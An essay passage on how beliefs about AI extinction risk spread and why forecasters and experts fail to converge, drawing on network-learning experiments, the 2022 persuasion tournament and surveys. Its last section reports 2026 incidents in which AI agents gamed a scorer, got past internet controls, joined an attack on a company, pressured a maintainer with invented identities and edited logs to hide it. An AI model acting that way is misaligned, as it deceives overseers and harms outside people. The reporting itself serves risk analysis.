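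The earlier example, with clues that are right two times in three, shows how much it can help the group when someone follows her own clue. Suppose the first two choices match. If the third person copies them, which gives her the best chance of being right, she and everyone after her are right 80% of the time. If she follows her own clue instead, she is right only 67% of the time, but the group ends up on the right answer about 85% of the time, because a contrary choice from her makes later people consult their own clues again. Angela Hung and Charles Plott found that people behave differently when they are paid for the majority being right, or for matching the others, than when they are paid for being right themselves. People who write about AI risk usually get approval or disapproval for a stated view long before anyone could reward its accuracy.

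Participants also make a mistake that strengthens cascades. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that they don't realise they should ignore verdicts given late in a cascade, and that a clue strong enough to break a cascade doesn't always do so. The first finding may explain the second. A clue that is right nine times in ten has a likelihood ratio of 9, which should outweigh the odds of 4 to 1 behind a cascade. But someone who treats ten identical verdicts as ten separate clues thinks the odds are 1,024 to 1 and dismisses her own clue.

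Other experiments let people revise their answers repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' answers. Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri, and separately Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, tested whether participants reason as Bayesians or just follow the majority of their neighbours. In both experiments many followed the majority, especially when they knew less about who was linked to whom. That makes sense, because people who don't know the links can't tell whether two neighbours are repeating a third person. In an experiment with only three people in each network, behaviour was much closer to the Bayesian ideal, and Zollman suggests that people may reason in more sophisticated ways in small groups.

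When people follow the majority, a wrong answer can persist. Suppose eleven people form a ring, each starting with an answer that has a two-thirds chance of being right, and each repeatedly adopts the majority view among herself and her two neighbours. If two neighbours both start with the wrong answer, they will never change, because each always sees at least two votes out of three for it. The chance that the ring starts with such a pair is 64%, though most of its members will usually be right. In a complete network of eleven, everyone adopts the overall majority view after one round, so the whole group is right 88% of the time and wrong 12% of the time.

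In a laboratory experiment, Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, gave participants only noisy information from their part of the network. Larger networks with fewer local connections were less likely to agree on the correct action when the signals were unevenly distributed, and wrong beliefs persisted in small clusters. Conflicting interests did not cause these failures, since the participants shared the same goal.

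Experiments on numerical estimates test the averaging model more directly. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked questions such as what percentage of people in a picture of a crowd were wearing hats, and let participants revise their answers after seeing others' estimates. Half of the groups with percentage questions estimated the opposite quantity, such as the percentage not wearing hats. A general tendency to guess low would push the two sets of groups in opposite directions, so the experimenters could distinguish it from an effect of the network.

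When some participants had many more connections than others, the group's estimate moved towards the first guesses of the well-connected participants, as the averaging model predicts. Jordi Brandts and colleagues found the same bias in a separate experiment. In networks where everyone had equal influence, Becker and colleagues found that the group's mean became more accurate, whereas pure averaging would leave it unchanged. They attribute this to people with better estimates changing them less. Suppose the true figure is 30% and two people guess 28% and 60%, a mean of 44%. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves halfway towards the first, the mean falls to 37.6%.

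This improvement depends on accurate people changing their estimates less than others do. Someone who has looked carefully at a crowd may well have a sense of how good her estimate is. People who have studied AI extinction may also be reluctant to change their views, as the self-described experts at Kestin and Soares's event mostly were, but nobody can tell whether this is because they are closer to the truth.

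In one experiment by Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson, a small-world network had smaller individual and group errors than a complete network, although the averaging model ranks the complete network among the best. Bandit models can't explain this either, since nobody was testing anything and no option could be abandoned too early. The result comes from a single experiment, but it suggests that hearing from fewer people may have some advantage that doesn't depend on feedback. Luca Corazzini and colleagues found that participants failed to discount repeated information, which fits the averaging model, but the overall results in their two networks did not fit it.

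The kind of question matters too. In *Belief diffusion in social networks* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2015), participants chose between two answers or "I do not know", saw a summary of their neighbours' choices, and could change their minds several times. Opinions developed very differently for logical and factual questions, possibly because someone shown the right answer to a puzzle can often check it herself, but can only trust or distrust a stated fact. The case for AI catastrophe includes both logical and factual claims, and some of the factual ones concern systems that don't exist yet.

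Nearly all of these participants exchanged answers or numbers. Some people in Mäs and Flache's experiment exchanged arguments, but it measured polarization, not accuracy. There is much less laboratory evidence about networks in which people pass on reasons, which is how most people hear about AI risk.

### What a visible score changes

If Derex and Boyd's experiment had hidden the scores, a student visiting another pair after 36 trials would have found two people using unfamiliar ingredients, with no way to tell whether their remedy was better or worse than hers. She might have kept to her own approach or adopted the more common one, but either way she would not have known which ingredients to combine. In the actual experiment, isolation produced variety between the groups, and students used the scores to choose what to take from it when the groups met.

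Research teams that think separately about the existential claim would be in that student's position. They would probably come up with different arguments and could hear each other's at a meeting, but the arguments would have no scores. For proxy tests and research approaches, the teams would have something more like a score, so the case for partly separate groups is better there.

Without scores, people also can't copy the best performer, so they are left with copying the majority or somebody they respect. Barkoczi and Galesic's results don't transfer directly to beliefs about AI extinction, even if they might seem to favour a well-connected community in this case, because their simulated people were still searching a landscape with payoffs.

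People can learn from feedback whom to listen to as well as what to believe. In estimation tasks where participants get feedback and may change their contacts, groups can outperform their best members working alone. Nobody has a track record on human extinction that others could use to decide whom to listen to.

Comparing the search and estimation experiments doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the tasks differ in other ways. Each attempt in a search task produces new information, while participants in estimation tasks mostly recombine what they knew at the start. Search tasks pay for points earned along the way, so exploring can mean giving up earnings, which isn't a concern for estimators who are paid for accuracy. The experiments also vary different features of the network. Search experiments mostly compare networks that spread information quickly with ones that spread it slowly,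 and estimation experiments mostly compare networks where members have equal influence with ones where some have more.

The same network feature can have opposite effects in experiments with and without feedback. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports that a centralized network can help people search, provided that the people at the centre and the rest pay attention to each other. In Becker and colleagues' estimation task, a well-connected minority pulled the group towards its own first guesses. A central player with a high score can spread a good solution, but a central estimator spreads her guess whether or not it is good.

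Participants can still correct mistakes when scores are noisy, because they can average repeated scores. In the number-guessing game, suppose the best peak is worth 5 points more than the next one. Participants who guessed once at each peak would rank them wrongly about 24% of the time, but those who averaged ten guesses at each would do so only about 1% of the time. Participants who only exchange estimates of a crowd can't correct mistakes this way, and neither can people who exchange credences in the existential claim.

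### Questions with known answers

In the estimation experiments, as in the discussion of AI extinction, people revise their beliefs without learning who is right. But the experimenter knew how many people were wearing hats. She could pay participants for accuracy, which gave them a reason to report what they really thought, and she could say afterwards which network had done better. Nobody can do either for the claim about extinction. A promise to pay whoever turns out to be right is worthless to someone who predicts extinction, because she could not collect the money if she were right.

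The questions were also about ordinary things. Most people have seen many crowds, so their guesses contain some information, and if their errors are partly independent, seeing other people's guesses can improve their own. Beliefs about AI extinction may rest largely on the same few arguments, so errors in those beliefs may be less independent.

Finally, the groups met briefly. The number-guessing game allowed 20 seconds a round, and many of the other tasks fit into a single session. Participants in such a session have little time to form camps, build reputations to protect, or lose interest and leave, all of which can happen over years of arguing about AI.

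These differences matter more for some findings than for others. Participants over-counted repeated verdicts and drifted towards the views of well-connected people even though they had money at stake and no reputation to defend, so it would be surprising if people outside the laboratory did neither. The finding that equal networks make estimates more accurate is much less safe to generalise, because it relies on people having some sense of how good their estimates are. People outside the laboratory do have the advantage of time to trace where a claim came from, something few of these experiments allowed.

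## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on AI extinction risk

In 2022 and 2023, researchers ran two exercises in which participants exchanged reasons about the risk of extinction from AI for weeks or months. Nobody could check the answers, but the long exchanges make the exercises a rough test of the models. If people disagree because they hold different arguments, as in NormAN, their views should converge over that time. If they weigh the same arguments differently, they should end up roughly where they began, and changing who talks to whom should not bring them closer.

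### The tournament and its rewards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests methods of prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, mostly about politics and economics.

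In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third stage the organisers formed teams that included both, and in the last each team read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts. Derex and Boyd's students also began in separate groups and met later, but they could see which remedy had scored higher.

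The organisers could pay for accuracy on short-run questions that would resolve within a few years. For extinction by 2100, payment would come too late to matter, and survival would not settle the disagreement. If one person puts the risk at 0.4% and another at 3%, they give survival probabilities of 0.996 and 0.97, so survival would favour the first forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were. The idea is that careful people who study the same evidence should reach similar answers, so studying the evidence carefully is a good way to predict what others will say. The organisers also gave prizes for reasons that persuaded other people.

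Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) notes that earlier experiments had validated reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. But researchers can check a scoring method against the truth only on questions that eventually get answers. On other questions, an information cascade could lead everyone to the same wrong answer, and they could still earn the full reward by predicting each other's forecasts.

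### What the two groups predicted

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The extinction definition is narrower than the existential claim, because it excludes a permanent collapse that leaves a million survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the overall medians, and the last row of the table covers AI alone.

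| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

The experts' odds of human extinction from AI were about eight times the superforecasters'. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

These small estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody has shown how much less. Even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller,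 it could still change an estimate by a factor of about a thousand.

Much of the disagreement remained when the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparable effect on the economy, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered this later survey, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between their odds fell only from about nine to about six, so most of the gap concerned what would happen once AGI existed.

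People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that some people start out more pessimistic about how well humanity copes with danger in general, or that they use small probabilities differently. Different information about AI would not explain why their estimates for the other risks were also higher.

Participants who predicted other people's forecasts best gave lower estimates of every risk. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting events, this favours the sceptics. But superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The organisers note that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. A close-knit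 group can do well on this measure because its members know each other, and critics of the AI safety community worry about the same closeness there.

### Four months with little movement

The institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the payments for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed report of the tournament, reports that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion.

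Participants discussed AI less over the four months than that suggests. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that the organisers had spread persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, asking each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraging everyone to look at more. He met one person who doubted that AI could understand causality, and pointed him to work that made the problem look solvable. This did not bring the man round, and McCluskey suspected that he had other doubts of the same kind. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning in the part of the tournament he saw.

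Other participants described a slow exchange among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said he waited more than a week for comments on his forecasts and had forgotten his reasoning by then. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a written comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were unusually committed to their views, they would have been harder to persuade than experts in general. Recruitment may have had a similar effect, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup.

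The tournament is therefore weak evidence against the argument-exchange models, because arguments need time to circulate in a NormAN community and the participants had little time for any one topic.

### Eight weeks on the disagreement itself

In April and May 2023, the institute followed up with a smaller project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary with the main figures.

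The project recruited eleven "concerned" participants, all of them experts, through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and through the wider effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

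| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. On the logarithmic scale that Hallgren and colleagues use for pooling, the gap shrank by only 8%. Even this may overstate the effect of the discussion, because many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard in the project.

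Suppose the groups had differed only in the arguments they held, and everyone had started with a credence of 3%, a made-up figure. The concerned group's arguments would then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 11, and the sceptics' about 1/31. If the two sets of arguments were independent and the groups shared all of them, everyone would end at about 1%. With a different starting credence, the groups would still agree, but on a different figure.

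The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not why the participants failed to agree, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the report noticed an exception. The concerned group's summary of its own position began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised that position.

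The omission could matter a great deal. Someone who thinks a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance if the earlier ones have happened, gets a risk of 0.1%. Someone who thinks safety needs five things to go right, each with a 95% chance, gets a risk of 23%. These are close to the two groups' starting estimates. Each person sounds moderate about every step, and both may know the same facts about AI. They differ in whether they treat catastrophe or survival as the outcome that depends on several things happening.

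The groups did describe their starting points differently. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Another reader of the report suggested that this reliance may come from the position itself, because anyone who predicts a break with the historical record has to explain why it will happen.

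The groups nearly agreed on some large questions. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long people would keep control after powerful AI arrives.

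### Questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would shift their views, though theoretical arguments had not. The concerned participants said they would worry less if AI progressed for years without one.

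Even so, the institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, were even weaker cruxes.

The rules of probability help to explain why such questions are so hard to find. Someone who expects an answer to raise her credence on average should raise it now. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the concerned group gives "yes" a 40% chance, and would move its estimate of the risk from 20% to 26% on a yes and to 16% on a no. The sceptics give "yes" a 10% chance, and would move from 0.12% to 0.6% on a yes and to 0.07% on a no. The gap of about 20 points would widen to 25 after a yes and shrink to 16 after a no. An observer who gives "yes" a 25% chance would expect the answer to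 leave a gap of about 18 points.

If both groups had given "yes" the same probability, the expected gap calculated with that probability would have been the same as before. A question's answer can be expected to bring people's views closer only if they disagree about what it will be. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts had differed little or not at all on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030, so the answers could not be expected to narrow the gap much.

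The groups also chose different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The institute concludes that investigating one group's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other. Even if a community ran all of these tests and shared every result, some members would still find many of them uninformative.

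### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

A community without feedback on extinction could still learn whom to trust if people who predict the near future well tended to agree about the far future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) evaluates forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

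Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual result, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
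| Best AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The results favour the experts' picture of AI progress, but all four reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore probably much closer to that of a single question than to the ratio of about 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

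The experts did not have this advantage on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions resolved so far with her estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Golub and Jackson's averaging works best when influence matches reliability, but accuracy on these questions doesn't show whose estimate of AI extinction risk deserves more influence.

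The questions may be part of the reason. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always expects the world to carry on as before would therefore score well until the first major break with the past, and the existential claim is that such a break will happen.

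The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. A median is much less useful when people form two camps. With 11 people near 0.1% and 11 near 20%, it falls between the camps, where nobody's forecast lies. Adding two people to either camp would move the median into that camp's range, so the figure would depend mainly on whom the organisers invited.

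The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts' view is better than the superforecasters' would rise ninefold, but only for their views on how fast AI develops.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournament participants are few and unusual, so surveys of the wider field are a useful check. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, published in 2024, in which roughly 40% of the AI researchers who answered gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes. This result is much closer to the concerned group's forecasts than to the sceptics'. The figure doesn't show how many of the respondents had studied the arguments.

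Field asked about this directly in an email survey of 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

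The clusters differed in what they had read. Field found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the step about self-preservation and resources in the usual case for AI risk. People who knew such terms were less likely to hold the tool view. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

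Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. This matches the argument-pool explanation, in which sceptics know fewer of the arguments. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and those who found the first arguments weak may have stopped reading. The sample also included safety researchers Field had reached through a fellowship programme, who knew the terms and were more worried.

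Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts and rate their beliefs before and after. Three of the texts warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to be confident that the texts had any effect, and contrasting texts produced similar responses. This is a weak test of whether arguments persuade, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and 24 people left before the end. It is still some evidence against the idea that one good explanation would persuade sceptical researchers.

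Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the wording. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% could easily agree with both.

### Which premises people dispute

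In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points where arguments diverge. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of *Lex Fridman Podcast* guests from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026, and to sort each premise by type, such as a present fact, a forecast, or a causal claim. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and had the models find the disagreements that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

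| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of these basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers spent much of their time on present facts, but about two-thirds of their basic disagreements concerned causes and forecasts. In one pair, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, agreed about the current state of the technology and treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether capabilities would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

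Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can narrow such disagreements over time, whereas disputes about values need negotiation. This seems right for disagreements about the speed of progress, which people can watch. Disagreements about whether a catastrophic failure would be recoverable are different, because people would have to observe the catastrophe to settle them.

One limit of the method is that language models did the classifying, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted chains of reasoning they checked. Another is that podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. Still, the adversarial collaboration had reached a similar result using a different method. The new study also found that speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so people could exchange many arguments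 without mentioning the premise they disagree about.

### Explaining the lack of convergence

Short exposure can explain much of the tournament's result, but it explains the collaboration less well, since the sceptics there spent a median of 80 hours and moved by 0.02 percentage points. Scholars in such projects rarely abandon their theories anyway. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. But most of those scholars could run a new experiment together, while the two groups on AI could not run one on extinction.

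Karger and colleagues favour weak incentives as the explanation. They argue that participants behaved less like Bayesian reasoners than like people who look for confirmation when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate also fits a network explanation, since someone who talks mainly with worried colleagues gets a biased sample of opinion. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts need not reflect weak incentives, because people can consistently agree about 2030 and disagree about 2100 if they think the danger comes only from much stronger systems. The sceptics faced no feedback on extinction either, so the same motive could explain why they did not change their minds.

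Different starting assumptions fit more of the evidence. They would explain why estimates of unrelated risks are correlated, why the groups chose different cruxes, and why people who could summarise the other side's case did not adopt it. Aumann's agreement theorem does not apply to people with different starting assumptions, because it assumes a common prior. Such people resemble Ann and Bo, whose views moved further apart after they read the same alarming reports because they disagreed about what the reports meant.

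Starting assumptions can still be criticised. Under Ord and colleagues' rule, a sceptic whose final estimate is 0.12% can give an argument for a 50% risk at most a 0.24% chance of being sound, or about one in 400. That is a lot of confidence that an argument defended by many experts is wrong. She could reply that killing everyone is so difficult that even a sound argument would imply a risk of only 2% by 2100. She can then give the argument a 6% chance. The concerned participant at 20% has to defend a 40% chance that the argument for 50% is sound, if she thinks the risk is otherwise negligible. Each can ask the other to justify these figures, which is more specific than asking her to hear the arguments again.

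People with the same knowledge can also give different numbers because they answer different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that is known to have a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone might reasonably say one in six when asked how confident to be that a star will come up. The same person might say four in six when asked whether a star could come up. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance of this kind. If so, someone who counts only demonstrated routes to extinction will give a much lower figure than someone who counts every route that nobody has ruled out.

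Averaging models also fit the results poorly. They predict that the groups would move towards each other's credences, but the concerned median moved a fifth of the way and the sceptical median less than a thousandth. A missing network link doesn't explain the continued disagreement, because the project put the two groups in direct contact for eight weeks. Bringing isolated people into the discussion may still help those who have not heard the arguments, as many of Field's respondents had not, but discussion did little for people who had heard the arguments and could repeat them.

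A network effect may nevertheless be keeping the two sides from changing their views. The collaboration found that, for both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether their own peers changed their minds. If everyone waits for their peers to change first, nobody will, even when each person privately finds the other side's case a little stronger than before.

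## Partial feedback from AI systems and from past cases

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration finished in 2023 by naming things AI might do by 2030 that would change their minds. AI agents (models that act on computers over many steps with little supervision) have since done things close to some of them. Evidence from real systems therefore now supports part of the existential claim, though the rest still depends on argument.

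The table lists the five steps of a standard argument for the claim, with made-up probabilities for two readers. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Sceptical reader | Concerned reader |
|---|---|---|
| Systems become very capable | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| They acquire unintended aims | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They act on them against instructions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People fail to stop them | 0.2 | 0.8 |
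| The harm is permanent | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All five | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| All five, if the first three become certain | 6% | 64% |

If evidence confirmed the first three steps, both readers would multiply their estimates by 6.7, and the concerned reader's estimate would still be more than ten times the sceptic's. This evidence can make people more worried without reducing their disagreement, unless it also bears on whether people could stop such systems and recover.

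### What people have observed at each step

The most feedback has been about capability, which has grown faster than most forecasters expected, as the resolved benchmark questions showed. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase probably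 came from AI doing AI research.

Measurement problems weaken this feedback. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains. Once every strong model gets full marks, a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of 1 between a slightly better model and a vastly better one, so it can't distinguish them. METR's tests also cover tasks, and a model that can finish a task that takes weeks may still be unable to outcompete human institutions.

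People have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour and from the reasoning it writes out before acting. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, examined the agents' written reasoning and found that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so as to trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In its technical report, OpenAI admits that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

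Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to try to pass the test by any means available. But this is a narrow aim, and the usual argument for catastrophe depends on aims that last longer and reach further. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic found no sign of such aims in its own incidents, in which four models entered outside systems during tests. In Greenblatt's account, however, some of the OpenAI agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, which an agent pursuing only its own score would have no reason to do. OpenAI attributes its agents' unofficial cooperation to training that rewarded cooperating.

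The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 were runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented human identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent.

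However, nobody had told these agents to leave real people alone, so they acted against the testers' wishes, which is weaker than breaking an explicit ban. AISI also does not yet know how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. OpenAI's agents came closer to the third step because they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also found that models in simulated workplaces covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next.

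So far people have stopped the agents every time, though sometimes late. On 27 June an alert showed OpenAI's staff that agents were misusing an internal service, but they let the test continue. They took the service offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were communicating again the next day, broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and went unnoticed until 19 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond earlier. AISI shut its agents down within an hour of an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The maintainer had refused the harmful code, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

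METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses the fourth step more directly. METR examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring measures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. This finding is close to the demonstration that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said would shift their views. But it is a judgement of what agents could plausibly do, and nobody has shown an agent copying itself and surviving attempts to shut it down.

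On permanence there is no evidence at all. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and OpenAI and Hugging Face could contain the July attack.

### One incident and two likelihood ratios

Both readers can accept every fact about the Hugging Face attack and still draw different conclusions. The concerned reader notes that agents pursued an aim nobody gave them, persisted for days, got around controls and worked together, as the argument led her to expect. She thinks such an incident was three times as likely to happen by 2026 if the existential claim is true as it was if the claim is false.

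The sceptic thinks such incidents would be common in either case. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. AI systems have been finding unintended ways to score well for at least a decade. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it later walked the letter back.

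The table starts the two readers at the medians that the adversarial collaboration ended with. The probabilities of the incident are made up.

| | Concerned reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the existential claim before | 20% | 0.12% |
| Probability of such an incident if the claim is true | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability if it is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.2 |
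| Credence after | 43% | 0.14% |

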